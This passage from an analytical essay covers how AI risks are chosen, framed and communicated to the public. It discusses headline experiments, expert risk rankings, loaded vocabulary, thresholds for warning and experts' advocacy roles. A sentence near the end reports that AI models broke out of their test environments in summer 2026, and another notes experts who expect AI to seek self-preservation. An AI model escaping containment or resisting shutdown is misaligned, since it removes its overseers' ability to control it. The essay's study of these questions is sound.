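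| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
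| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. Six of the seven changes in ratings of immediate harm were also upward, though only one of those was clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen. The exception was a 0.42-point drop in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment included only Americans, so it can't rule out that British participants had reacted differently. People in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

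This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination or job loss, but weaker evidence against the second premise as a whole. A participant can rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, but an editor with one front page cannot lead with both. The control group also read nothing, whereas in ordinary life the alternative to a story about extinction is often a story about something else, such as biased hiring software. Readers who never see that other story miss what they would have learned from it. Reading five headlines in one sitting may also affect people differently from months of coverage.

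Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from the experiments. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites them as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, describing discussion of long-term risks as "not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present problems.

### Distraction in institutions, funding and law

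Critics who make the distraction argument are mostly talking about legislators, funders and regulators. A survey of the public cannot show what these groups prioritise. Their time and money are limited, so what they spend on one risk is unavailable for another. Bristow and colleagues describe the complaint that AI safety advocates recruited students more effectively, placed sympathisers in influential positions and shaped how governments responded, while people working on present harms struggled for money and attention. They also note that some AI safety researchers dispute this imbalance, and they give no figures that would settle the question.

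According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords warned that policymakers must not let exaggerated fears about human survival distract them from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material, though its committee would not rule out catastrophe. The same essay argues that both sides of this debate neglect the Global South, where misinformation campaigns disrupted politics in Kenya and elsewhere before today's chatbots existed.

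*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their legislative proposals. The second is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harm AI causes today.

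For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that warnings caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and increased the fear. Extra investment could in any case pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy discussions, but point out that many academics and civil society figures signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside them.

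This is a reasonable criticism of the first effect. Warnings may still have added to an investment boom that began for other reasons, and the lack of evidence doesn't rule this out. One of the lead researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, so critics have some reason to check the analysis closely. The fourth effect is the most plausible cause of real displacement, because legislative time is scarce.

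An essay by CeSIA's head suggests that extinction has not taken over governments' agendas. At the most recent G7 meeting it discusses, child safety was the main AI priority, and ministers left loss of control out of their declaration. The essay describes policymakers as "busy regulating bias and deepfakes". CeSIA's head wants them to worry more about extinction and so has a motive to portray them as neglecting it, but the ministers' declaration is easy to check.

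The clearest competition for officials' time comes from industry, which takes more time from AI safety and AI ethics advocates than either group could take from the other. The essay cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which counted 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, academics had one, and civil society had 12. Safety and ethics advocates do compete for those 12, and a meeting about extinction may leave no time for one about discrimination.

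In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) responds to the *Nature* editorial by arguing that people can care about both kinds of risk and that regulators have to deal with both, partly because decisions made now may limit later options. Price also concedes that time and money are limited and that someone has to choose how to spend them. Some measures, such as a duty to report serious incidents, address both kinds of risk. Others compete for resources, since an inspector who is testing whether a model can design weapons can't check a bank's lending software at the same time.

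Researchers could use the surge of attention in September 2026 to test the claim. They could compare the number of bills, grants and enforcement actions on discrimination, deepfakes and privacy in the months before and after Coxon's resignation, though they would have to allow for the midterm elections, which disrupted legislative work at the same time. A drop that appeared only in places where extinction had become a major subject would support the critics. For now, the second premise is true of page space and meeting time, doubtful as a claim about public concern, and unproven for law and funding.

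### Three risks out of twenty-four

Suppose the library now wants to publish a leaflet called "Three risks of AI". Its staff consult the study by Saeri and colleagues, who questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. The study covers 24 risks, from which the staff could choose (24 × 23 × 22) ÷ 6 = 2,024 different sets of three.

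The experts are far from a consensus that the librarians could use to choose the best list. Each expert named the three kinds of risk that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of the experts' lists, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have put each risk on about 12.5% of the lists, so the experts do agree to some extent.

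The study's experts also estimated how severe the harm from each risk would probably be if organisations and governments carried on as they are, and how likely each risk was to be catastrophic if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The library's leaflet would differ depending on which estimate it used to rank the risks.

| Rule | Three risks for the leaflet |
|---|---|
| Most often among the experts' top three concerns | weapons and cyberattacks; power centralisation; disinformation |
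| Highest average severity if current practices continue | dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; weapons and cyberattacks |
| Highest chance of catastrophe despite precautions | dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident, or an AI system pursuing the wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The rankings diverge further lower down, where people's overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of this difference arises because every expert could choose any risk as a concern but rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk's severity.

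A library that followed these experts would probably disappoint both of the best-known campaigning camps. None of the three lists includes discrimination, a central concern of AI ethics advocates. The lists also omit AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, although the dangerous capabilities category covers some of the same scenarios.

The third premise says that only values can decide between the rules. Even severity, which looks like the most factual of them, relies on a scale that required several value judgements. Saeri and colleagues had to put deaths, money and damage to democracy on one scale. They counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. If those thresholds are taken as equivalent, a human life is worth $100,000, which few people would accept. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds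 may not match, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that every year.

How researchers group the risks also affects their ranking. The study lists disinformation, which 22.1% of experts named as a top concern, separately from the loss of a shared sense of reality, which 21.6% named. A leaflet writer could easily treat these as one problem. If no expert picked both, then 43.7% picked at least one, which would put the combined risk far ahead of weapons and cyberattacks. Combining them would make little difference if mostly the same experts picked both.

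The librarians would still have to make value judgments if they chose risks by lottery. The 24 risks fall into seven broader groups of unequal size. Six risks concern society, the economy and the environment, while two concern privacy and security. If the librarians drew from all 24, a risk from the larger of these groups would be three times as likely to be drawn first as one from the smaller. If they first drew a group and then a risk from it, the two groups would have equal chances. Either way, they would be assuming that a risk's chance of being chosen shouldn't depend on how likely or serious it is.

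Price proposes a rule from risk management: the more disastrous a possible harm, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule is a strong reason not to dismiss extinction just because it seems unlikely, but it does not help much with choosing three risks. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. If the threshold for ignoring a risk is low, the librarians could not safely ignore any of them, but would still have to cut 21.

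Campaigners often choose the issues most likely to move their audience. For instance, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends talking about everyday harms such as job disruption because extinction warnings have not produced lasting public action. Studies can test whether a message moves people, but somebody still has to decide what the message should encourage.

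The third premise therefore holds, though it doesn't make every list equally good. Once the librarians have settled on a purpose, they can use facts to rule out many selections. If they want to warn residents about the most severe harms, the study gives them a reason to prefer dangerous capabilities to overreliance, but little reason to prefer them to power centralisation, because dangerous capabilities and power centralisation have average severity scores of 3.49 and 3.47 out of 5, respectively. Weapons and cyberattacks appear in all three lists, so the librarians can defend including them without deciding which rule is right.

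The makeup of the expert panel is another reason for caution. Some experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Also, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and a panel with more members from Africa or South Asia might have produced different lists.

### Leaving out the benefits

All 2,024 possible leaflets describe only harms. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts about the benefits of AI, and they did not measure what precautions would cost or how well particular ones would work. They acknowledge that their ranking reflects perceived danger and is not a cost-benefit analysis. That limit is sensible for a study of risks, but it becomes a problem if someone uses the ranking to argue that society should slow AI development, since a slower pace could delay benefits as well as harms.

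The UN consultation shows that this omission can also divide countries. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the computers, skills and infrastructure to use AI. For many of them, going without AI is one of the dangers. A leaflet that lists only the harms of using AI, or a campaign that presents any spread of AI as a loss, leaves out their main concern.

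People who want faster development can make the same mistake by leaving out the risks. A company that publishes stories about cured patients but never mentions cyberattacks omits information its readers need just as much.

Whether a speaker has to include benefits depends on what they claim. People can understand a warning about a single hazard, such as "AI can help criminals write malware", without hearing about drug discovery, but they cannot judge a recommendation such as "The government should delay the release of new models" without knowing what they might lose through the delay. By the same standard, a company can advertise a diagnostic tool without discussing extinction, but if it argues that safety rules cause deaths, it should say what harm the rules are meant to prevent. The title also affects what readers expect. A list of three risks can be called "Three risks of AI", but it would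 mislead people if it were called "How AI will change your life".

### What makes a selection defensible

The conclusion that every selection takes a side is true only in some senses. If the librarians choose their three risks by severity, they are judging that severe harms deserve more space than common or unjust ones. People who give priority to the worst-off may reject that judgement, so the reasons for the selection may not be neutral. The selection will probably also affect what residents worry about. But the librarians can still be neutral in aim, because they need not want to help either camp. They can also be neutral in treatment if they apply the same rule to every risk, regardless of who campaigns about it.

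Some values are also more widely shared than others. AI safety advocates, AI ethics advocates and accelerationists all think a cyberattack on a hospital would be bad. Selecting risks based on this kind of agreement still depends on values, but it does not favor any of these groups. The choice becomes difficult when the librarians have to choose between such an attack and a harm to a small group, or between a likely harm and an unlikely but far worse one.

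Stating the rule for choosing risks is the most useful thing a speaker can do. A line at the foot of the leaflet might read, "We chose the three risks that experts rated most severe over five years; other experts would choose differently." Readers who care more about discrimination could then see why it is missing and object to the rule, without having to guess at the librarians' motives. The librarians should also choose the rule before they see which risks it selects. If they look at all three rankings and then adopt the one that includes the risk they most want to mention, the statement is accurate but readers don't learn how they really chose. They could guard against this by announcing the rule before they consult the study, and by keeping it for next year's edition even if they dislike the result.

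Speakers can also say what they left out. Saeri and colleagues asked about the welfare of AI systems but removed it from their main charts because their scale of harms did not fit the question. They explain this and warn readers not to conclude that experts consider the subject unimportant. By contrast, the joint submission that CeSIA refused to sign referred to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" without naming any, so officials could not tell which risks its signatories had in mind.

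An organization can state its rule for choosing topics and still have a poor rule. A trade association could announce that it covers only the benefits of what its members sell. Readers would understand its position, but they wouldn't take its leaflets as a general guide to AI. Similarly, a safety group might cover only extinction because it considers that the worst outcome. It may be honest, well informed and even right about the priority, but its choice of risks is part of its argument, and readers should treat it that way. The library has to meet a higher standard because it offers its leaflet to every resident as information.

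## Choosing words and deciding how much evidence justifies a warning

Once the librarians have settled on the three risks their leaflet will cover, they still have to choose words to describe each one and decide how likely a danger must be before they warn residents about it. Both decisions depend partly on values, even if the librarians don't want to favor a side.

### Framing

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do about it. During the cold war, for example, American news presented foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

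Two wordings can be logically equivalent and still lead to different choices. Entman retells an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When people read that one programme would save 200 for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When other participants read that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. Anyone writing a leaflet about AI has to choose between such wordings whenever they give a probability, since "a 5% chance of catastrophe" and "a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe" express the same estimate.

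Researchers call these equivalence frames. Emphasis frames, as *Equivalence and emphasis frames* explains, focus on different aspects of an issue. In an example Entman cites, most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. It is rational for readers to respond differently to emphasis frames, because they have received different considerations. They may also have a reason to respond differently to equivalent wordings. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) points out that listeners can sometimes infer something from a speaker's choice of wording. A doctor who says "95% of patients survive" probably means to reassure. If the librarians print both figures, they reveal less of their own opinion.

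### Words that imply a position

Most arguments about AI vocabulary concern emphasis. The terms below are common, and each makes one side's conclusion seem natural.

| Term | What it implies | A plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Opponents accept danger | Name the hazard, such as loss of control |
| Pro-human | Opponents are against humanity | Name the policy, such as a ban on superintelligence |
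| Doomer | Fear of AI is a temperament or a creed | Give the person's estimate |
| Race with China | The main danger is coming second, so speed is the remedy | "Companies in both countries are developing more capable models" |
| Innovation | New products are improvements, and rules hold them back | "Faster release of new models" |

Accelerationists who hope that AI will cure diseases also consider themselves "pro-human". "Doomer" covers both someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction and someone who thinks it nearly certain. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, treats both "doomer" and "accelerationist" as name-calling, although some people call themselves accelerationists. People can also use the word "race" to argue for slowing down. Coxon accused AI companies of racing, and he meant that the race was the danger.

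In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found a similar pattern in 57 interviews with AI professionals, combined with an analysis of newspaper articles and tweets. People who stressed risks tended to favour caution or a slowdown, and people who stressed innovation tended to favour continued or faster development. Few who discussed the morality of AI gave weight to both risks and innovation. The researchers recruited their interviewees through LinkedIn. They did not test whether the words changed anyone's opinion, so people may choose words that fit views they already hold.

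A loaded word can also rule out an option before anyone has examined it. In early 2020, scientists advising the British government on Covid-19 described restrictions on travel and movement as "draconian". According to *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos, 2023), this judgement helped exclude the restrictions from early consideration. The scientists had mixed it with a prediction about what the public would tolerate, which they could have stated separately.

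Replacing loaded words only partly solves the problem. Entman notes that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who avoids it may seem less credible or may not be understood. A leaflet that never mentioned "AI safety" would puzzle residents who had heard the phrase on the news. Entman also warns journalists that scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not challenge its main frame. If the librarians headed a page "Can we win the race with China?" and added a paragraph of doubts, most readers would still think about winning. The librarians would do better to give equal prominence to the view that falling behind is the main danger and the view that the competition itself is.

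### The experiment on humanlike language

Critics of AI coverage also object to anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were human, because they fear it gives people an inflated idea of what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited people in the United States online between January and May 2026 and collected 900 responses, which fell to 815 after they excluded people who did badly on a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of excerpts from published articles.

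Of these participants, 718 read neutral explainers about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. Each explainer had two versions with the same substance. One version of the language model explainer said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared how much opinions changed after each version on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control and whether AI will replace doctors.

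When they pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no difference on 12 of the 13 measures. The result for the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. There was weak evidence of an effect on that measure among people who read about language models, but one weak result among 13 could easily be due to chance.

The other 97 participants read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards, they had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a change and no change, so it measures the strength of the evidence rather than how far opinions moved. The result for loss of control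 was inconclusive. The evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility participants assigned to users and developers, and in their overall view of whether AI will replace workers.

The Doomsday result is less secure than the comparison of wordings, because the researchers compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, and everyone received them in the same order, so some of the lost confidence may come from the questions rather than the reading. The comparison between the two versions of the explainers avoids this problem because all their readers answered the same questions. The shift on AI's effect on society is more convincing because the researchers used the same question both times.

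Changing "thinks" to "calculates" will therefore probably have little immediate influence on readers, but describing many catastrophes may influence them a good deal. The experiment did not test repeated exposure, or terms that express a judgment about people or policies, such as "doomer" or "race with China". Hou and colleagues caution that small effects could still matter when the same language reaches millions of people.

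### When a danger is likely enough to mention

Choosing fair words does not tell the librarians whether the evidence is strong enough to print a warning at all. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that such decisions always involve values:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must judge when it is strong enough.
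3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Rudner would want to be more certain that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how certain the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

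The philosopher Carl Hempel called the risk of such mistakes inductive risk. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) shows that it arises well before anyone announces a conclusion. Researchers who expose laboratory animals to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, must decide how large a difference in cancer rates counts as a real effect. A strict standard produces fewer false positives, in which a harmless dose looks dangerous, but more false negatives, in which a dangerous dose looks harmless. Only a better experiment can reduce both. People who test AI models face the same trade-off when they decide how often a model must succeed at a harmful task before they call it dangerous. Douglas lets researchers use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence for or against a claim.

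A simple formula expresses this trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *C* the harm from a false alarm, which might include wasted money, delayed products and lost trust, and *L* the harm from a missed danger. Assume for now that a true warning prevents all of *L* and causes no harm of its own.

- Someone who warns raises a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of warning is (1 − *p*)*C*.
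- Someone who stays silent misses a real danger with probability *p*, so the expected cost of silence is *pL*.

Warning is the better choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the rule is to warn when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose Ana and Ben have studied the same evidence and both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Ana thinks missing a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and Ben thinks it would be 9 times as bad.

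| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed danger | 99*C* | 9*C* |
| Threshold for warning | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of warning | 0.95*C* | 0.95*C* |
| Expected cost of silence | 4.95*C* | 0.45*C* |
| Decision | Warn | Stay silent |

Ana and Ben agree on the facts but differ in values. Ben may, for instance, care more about the patients who would wait longer for treatment if a scare slowed research. It would be a mistake to say that Ana is exaggerating or that Ben is ignoring the evidence.

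People can disagree even if they assign the same values to *L* and *C*. As Roussos points out, two scientists who accept all the same facts may differ in concern because one dislikes uncertainty more. Someone who prefers a certain $10 to an even chance of $20 will often prefer to pay for precautions too. The most cautious policy is to minimise the worst possible loss. Under this policy, both Ana and Ben would warn however small *p* was, because *L* is larger than *C* for both. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considered this too pessimistic as a general policy but sensible in some situations, though he knew of no account of which ones.

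The result also depends on whether the warning would work. If it had a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, Ana would have to replace 99*C* with 9.9*C*. Her threshold would rise to about 9.2%, and she would stay silent too. A warning might also do harm. Anthis and colleagues suggest that "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" can get shortened to "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down, with a critical role in the decision to start the company. This is one anecdote, and they did not measure how often warnings backfire, but anyone who uses the formula has to consider that they might.

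The same test applies to people who reassure the public, because "AI will not destroy us" could also be wrong. Price compares such reassurance with the Space Shuttle programme, whose managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 while engineers estimated about 1 in 100. He concludes that setting aside the risk of extinction requires an exceptionally strong case. That follows if extinction is vastly worse than a false alarm. Accelerationists can reply that *C* is also large if the alarm leads to a long halt in medical research.

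If *L* is very large, the formula would require warnings about many far-fetched dangers. For example, if a missed danger is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for a warning is a probability of about one in a million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this works only if those probabilities are credible, which sceptics deny.

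Marc Andreessen, for example, demands extraordinary proof for extraordinary claims, as *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument. In the formula, the fact that a claim is extraordinary can lower *p* but does not change the threshold. Andreessen also objects that claims about AI extinction are untestable. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives one reason such claims are hard to test: even indirect evidence typically requires someone to build powerful AI, which would add to the danger if the danger exists. People who wait for decisive proof may therefore have to take the risk to get it. The lack of evidence still does not show that the probability is high.

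### Whether experts should only report probabilities

Jeffrey accepted that choosing a threshold requires values, and concluded that scientists should not choose one. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low to vaccinate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will therefore mislead either the doctor or the vet. If the scientist reports the probability instead, both can decide according to what is at stake for them.

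On this view, Ana and Ben should both tell the public only "5%". A parent, an investor and a senator could then apply their own thresholds. This would come close to neutrality in the reasons given, since neither expert would rely on a personal ranking of harms.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept this hypothesis or any other, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also conceded that his proposal required a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. Experts can report a range instead, such as 2% to 12%, but they must then decide how wide to make it.

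Douglas adds that Jeffrey's division of labour comes too late, because by the time experts report a probability, they have already made choices about methods and data that affected it, and the public cannot revisit those choices. She also argues that because people treat scientists as authorities, scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their errors. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed but defends a strengthened version of it for scientists who advise governments.

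Someone must also decide which probabilities to report. Experts could estimate the chance of countless events, so publishing a figure for human extinction suggests that people should pay attention to it. Roussos argues that raising an alarm always involves a judgement that something would be harmful. Even an expert who reports only a number still faces the earlier problem of choosing which risks to cover.

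These replies show that Jeffrey's advice can reduce the influence of values on expert communication but cannot eliminate it. If Ana warns and Ben says nothing, the public will think they disagree about the evidence, whereas if both say "5%", people learn that they agree.

### Why estimates of extinction risk differ so much

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Field cites two computer scientists at opposite extremes: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Ana and Ben, whose thresholds are 1% and 10%, would make different decisions only if their shared estimate lay between those figures. Someone whose estimate was 99% would have reason to stay silent only if they thought a false alarm at least 99 times as bad as the catastrophe, so the dispute between the extremes is mainly about facts.

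When the estimated chance of catastrophe is low, the decision to warn depends more on values. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should still warn if they consider a missed catastrophe more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and many people would judge extinction to be that bad. To justify silence, a sceptic needs an even lower estimate, or a reason to think that false alarms do great harm or that warnings do not work.

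Such estimates also limit how useful Jeffrey's proposal is in practice. A resident who hears "somewhere between 0 and 99%" cannot compare that range with a threshold. Averaging the two figures gives about 50%, which neither scientist believes. The resident has to decide whom to trust, or learn why the scientists disagree.

Some estimates may concern different events. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the death of all humans within a decade, while other people mean a permanent loss of control, or set no date. Estimates may also depend on the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of AGI contain assumptions about which abilities are valuable, and that people should weigh the social consequences when choosing a definition.

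To investigate the reasons for the disagreement, Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, of whom 111 took part. Their answers formed two clusters, which differed mostly over how the technology will behave. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

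The answers also suggest that some experts think a risk is exaggerated but still deserves attention. Field found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. This is consistent with the formula, since a person can think that others' estimates are too high while their own estimate is still above their threshold.

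Many respondents did not know the main arguments for concern. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that better explanations of basic concepts would help. But concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

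The survey has other weaknesses. Nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not reply, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. The survey also predates the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments, so fewer respondents might now agree that people can always switch AI off. Field did not ask respondents how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed catastrophe, so the survey cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from values.

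The librarians can still use it to write something more informative than a range. Their leaflet might read, "Some AI researchers think human extinction from AI is likely and others think the chance is close to zero, partly because they disagree about whether future systems will have goals of their own." The librarians need to decide how much evidence justifies including that sentence, and they can print that threshold in the leaflet too. Experts who issue warnings could also disclose how much evidence they require.

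## Experts who take sides and what it does to their credibility

Experts who think a danger deserves a warning have to decide how far to go, from just publishing a paper to campaigning for a law. Many scientists worry that campaigning would make the public trust them less, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. named four roles that experts can play in politics. Roussos explains them with Pielke's example of advising someone who wants to eat out. The table's last column applies the roles to the AI testing bill in the library's explainer.

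| Role | Advice about restaurants | Advice about the testing bill |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Research on nutrition | Published papers on how AI models behave |
| Science arbiter | The nearest vegan restaurant, if asked | How often a test misses a dangerous ability, if asked |
| Issue advocate | "Eat at this Thai place" | "Vote for the bill" |
| Honest broker | All the relevant restaurants, with help in comparing them | Several ways to deal with dangerous models, with the likely results of each |

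In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke doubts that many pure scientists exist, because research funders expect relevance and impact. He describes an issue advocate as someone who tries to narrow the range of choices, often to a single outcome, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen it, as a travel website does when it lists flights without telling anyone where to go. He regards advocacy as fundamental to democracy and thinks it is the role experts play most often.

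Pielke objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert presents advocacy as plain science. Suppose a researcher who wants a testing bill to pass tells legislators about every study in which such tests worked and omits the studies in which they failed. Each statement is accurate, but the legislators think they are hearing from a science arbiter. An opponent of the bill could mislead them in the same way by citing only the failures. Open advocates also want a particular outcome, but their listeners know this and can look for what they left out. Pielke warns that people who call themselves "science communicators" without thinking about their role can easily slip into stealth advocacy.

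Some stealth advocates may not realise what they are doing. According to Roussos, Pielke thinks science arbiters work well when people share values and the facts are fairly certain. Without those conditions, a debate that looks scientific can be about politics. The dispute about extinction from AI meets neither condition. A researcher may sincerely claim to report only the science while relying on a personal view of how much risk is tolerable.

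The honest broker role has problems too. Roussos points out that most problems have too many possible remedies to list, so experts list only those they judge feasible. An adviser who omits a ban on superintelligence because no legislature would pass it has narrowed the choice, as has one who omits the option of passing no new law. Garrard et al. (2016), in *Beyond advocacy*, argue that the contrast between honest brokers and biased advocates depends on an oversimplified idea of objectivity and ignores many useful roles in between. That criticism applies less to Pielke's own version, since he does not think advocates are inherently dishonest.

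### Raising the alarm

Pielke's roles assume that a problem is already on the agenda. Roussos adds an earlier stage, when somebody has to draw attention to the problem, and separates two kinds of advocacy that people often confuse. A scientist who says "The world is warming—take action!" wants officials to deal with a problem, while one who says "Implement a carbon tax!" wants a particular solution. The same person may say both, but calling for action does not commit them to a particular solution.

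The other roles are of little use at this stage. Officials cannot ask a science arbiter about a danger they have never heard of. A climate scientist who tried to be an honest broker of problems by raising poverty alongside global warming would have no special authority on poverty.

Two appeals from 2023 show the difference between raising an alarm and advocating a policy. The statement on extinction risk asked the world to prioritize the danger but proposed no law, while the open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. People who signed only the statement raised an alarm, while those who signed the letter also advocated a policy. A third appeal is harder to classify. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that more than 1,300 AI company employees signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools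 to slow automated AI development deliberately. This is advocacy because the request is specific, but the tools would also give governments a new option, and Pielke counts inventing new options as part of honest brokering.

Coxon's resignation post was criticized for raising an alarm without offering a solution. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) says in its headline that he failed to answer the most essential question, what people are supposed to do about it. He had asked other researchers to call for different conditions, though this is far from a plan. By Roussos's distinction, the lack of a plan is not a flaw in a warning. A model trainer may be well placed to notice a hazard at an AI company but have no special knowledge of how to write a law, and someone else can propose the remedy.

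Roussos sees a democratic problem with alarms, because scientists with different values will raise different problems and nobody elected them to set the agenda. This problem deserves to be taken seriously in AI because few alignment researchers are conservative. A field with more conservatives might have raised other alarms, or raised the same ones in other terms.

### The International AI Safety Report

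Pielke thinks that committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals do, because each person has biases and nobody knows everything relevant to a policy. A committee of this kind wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

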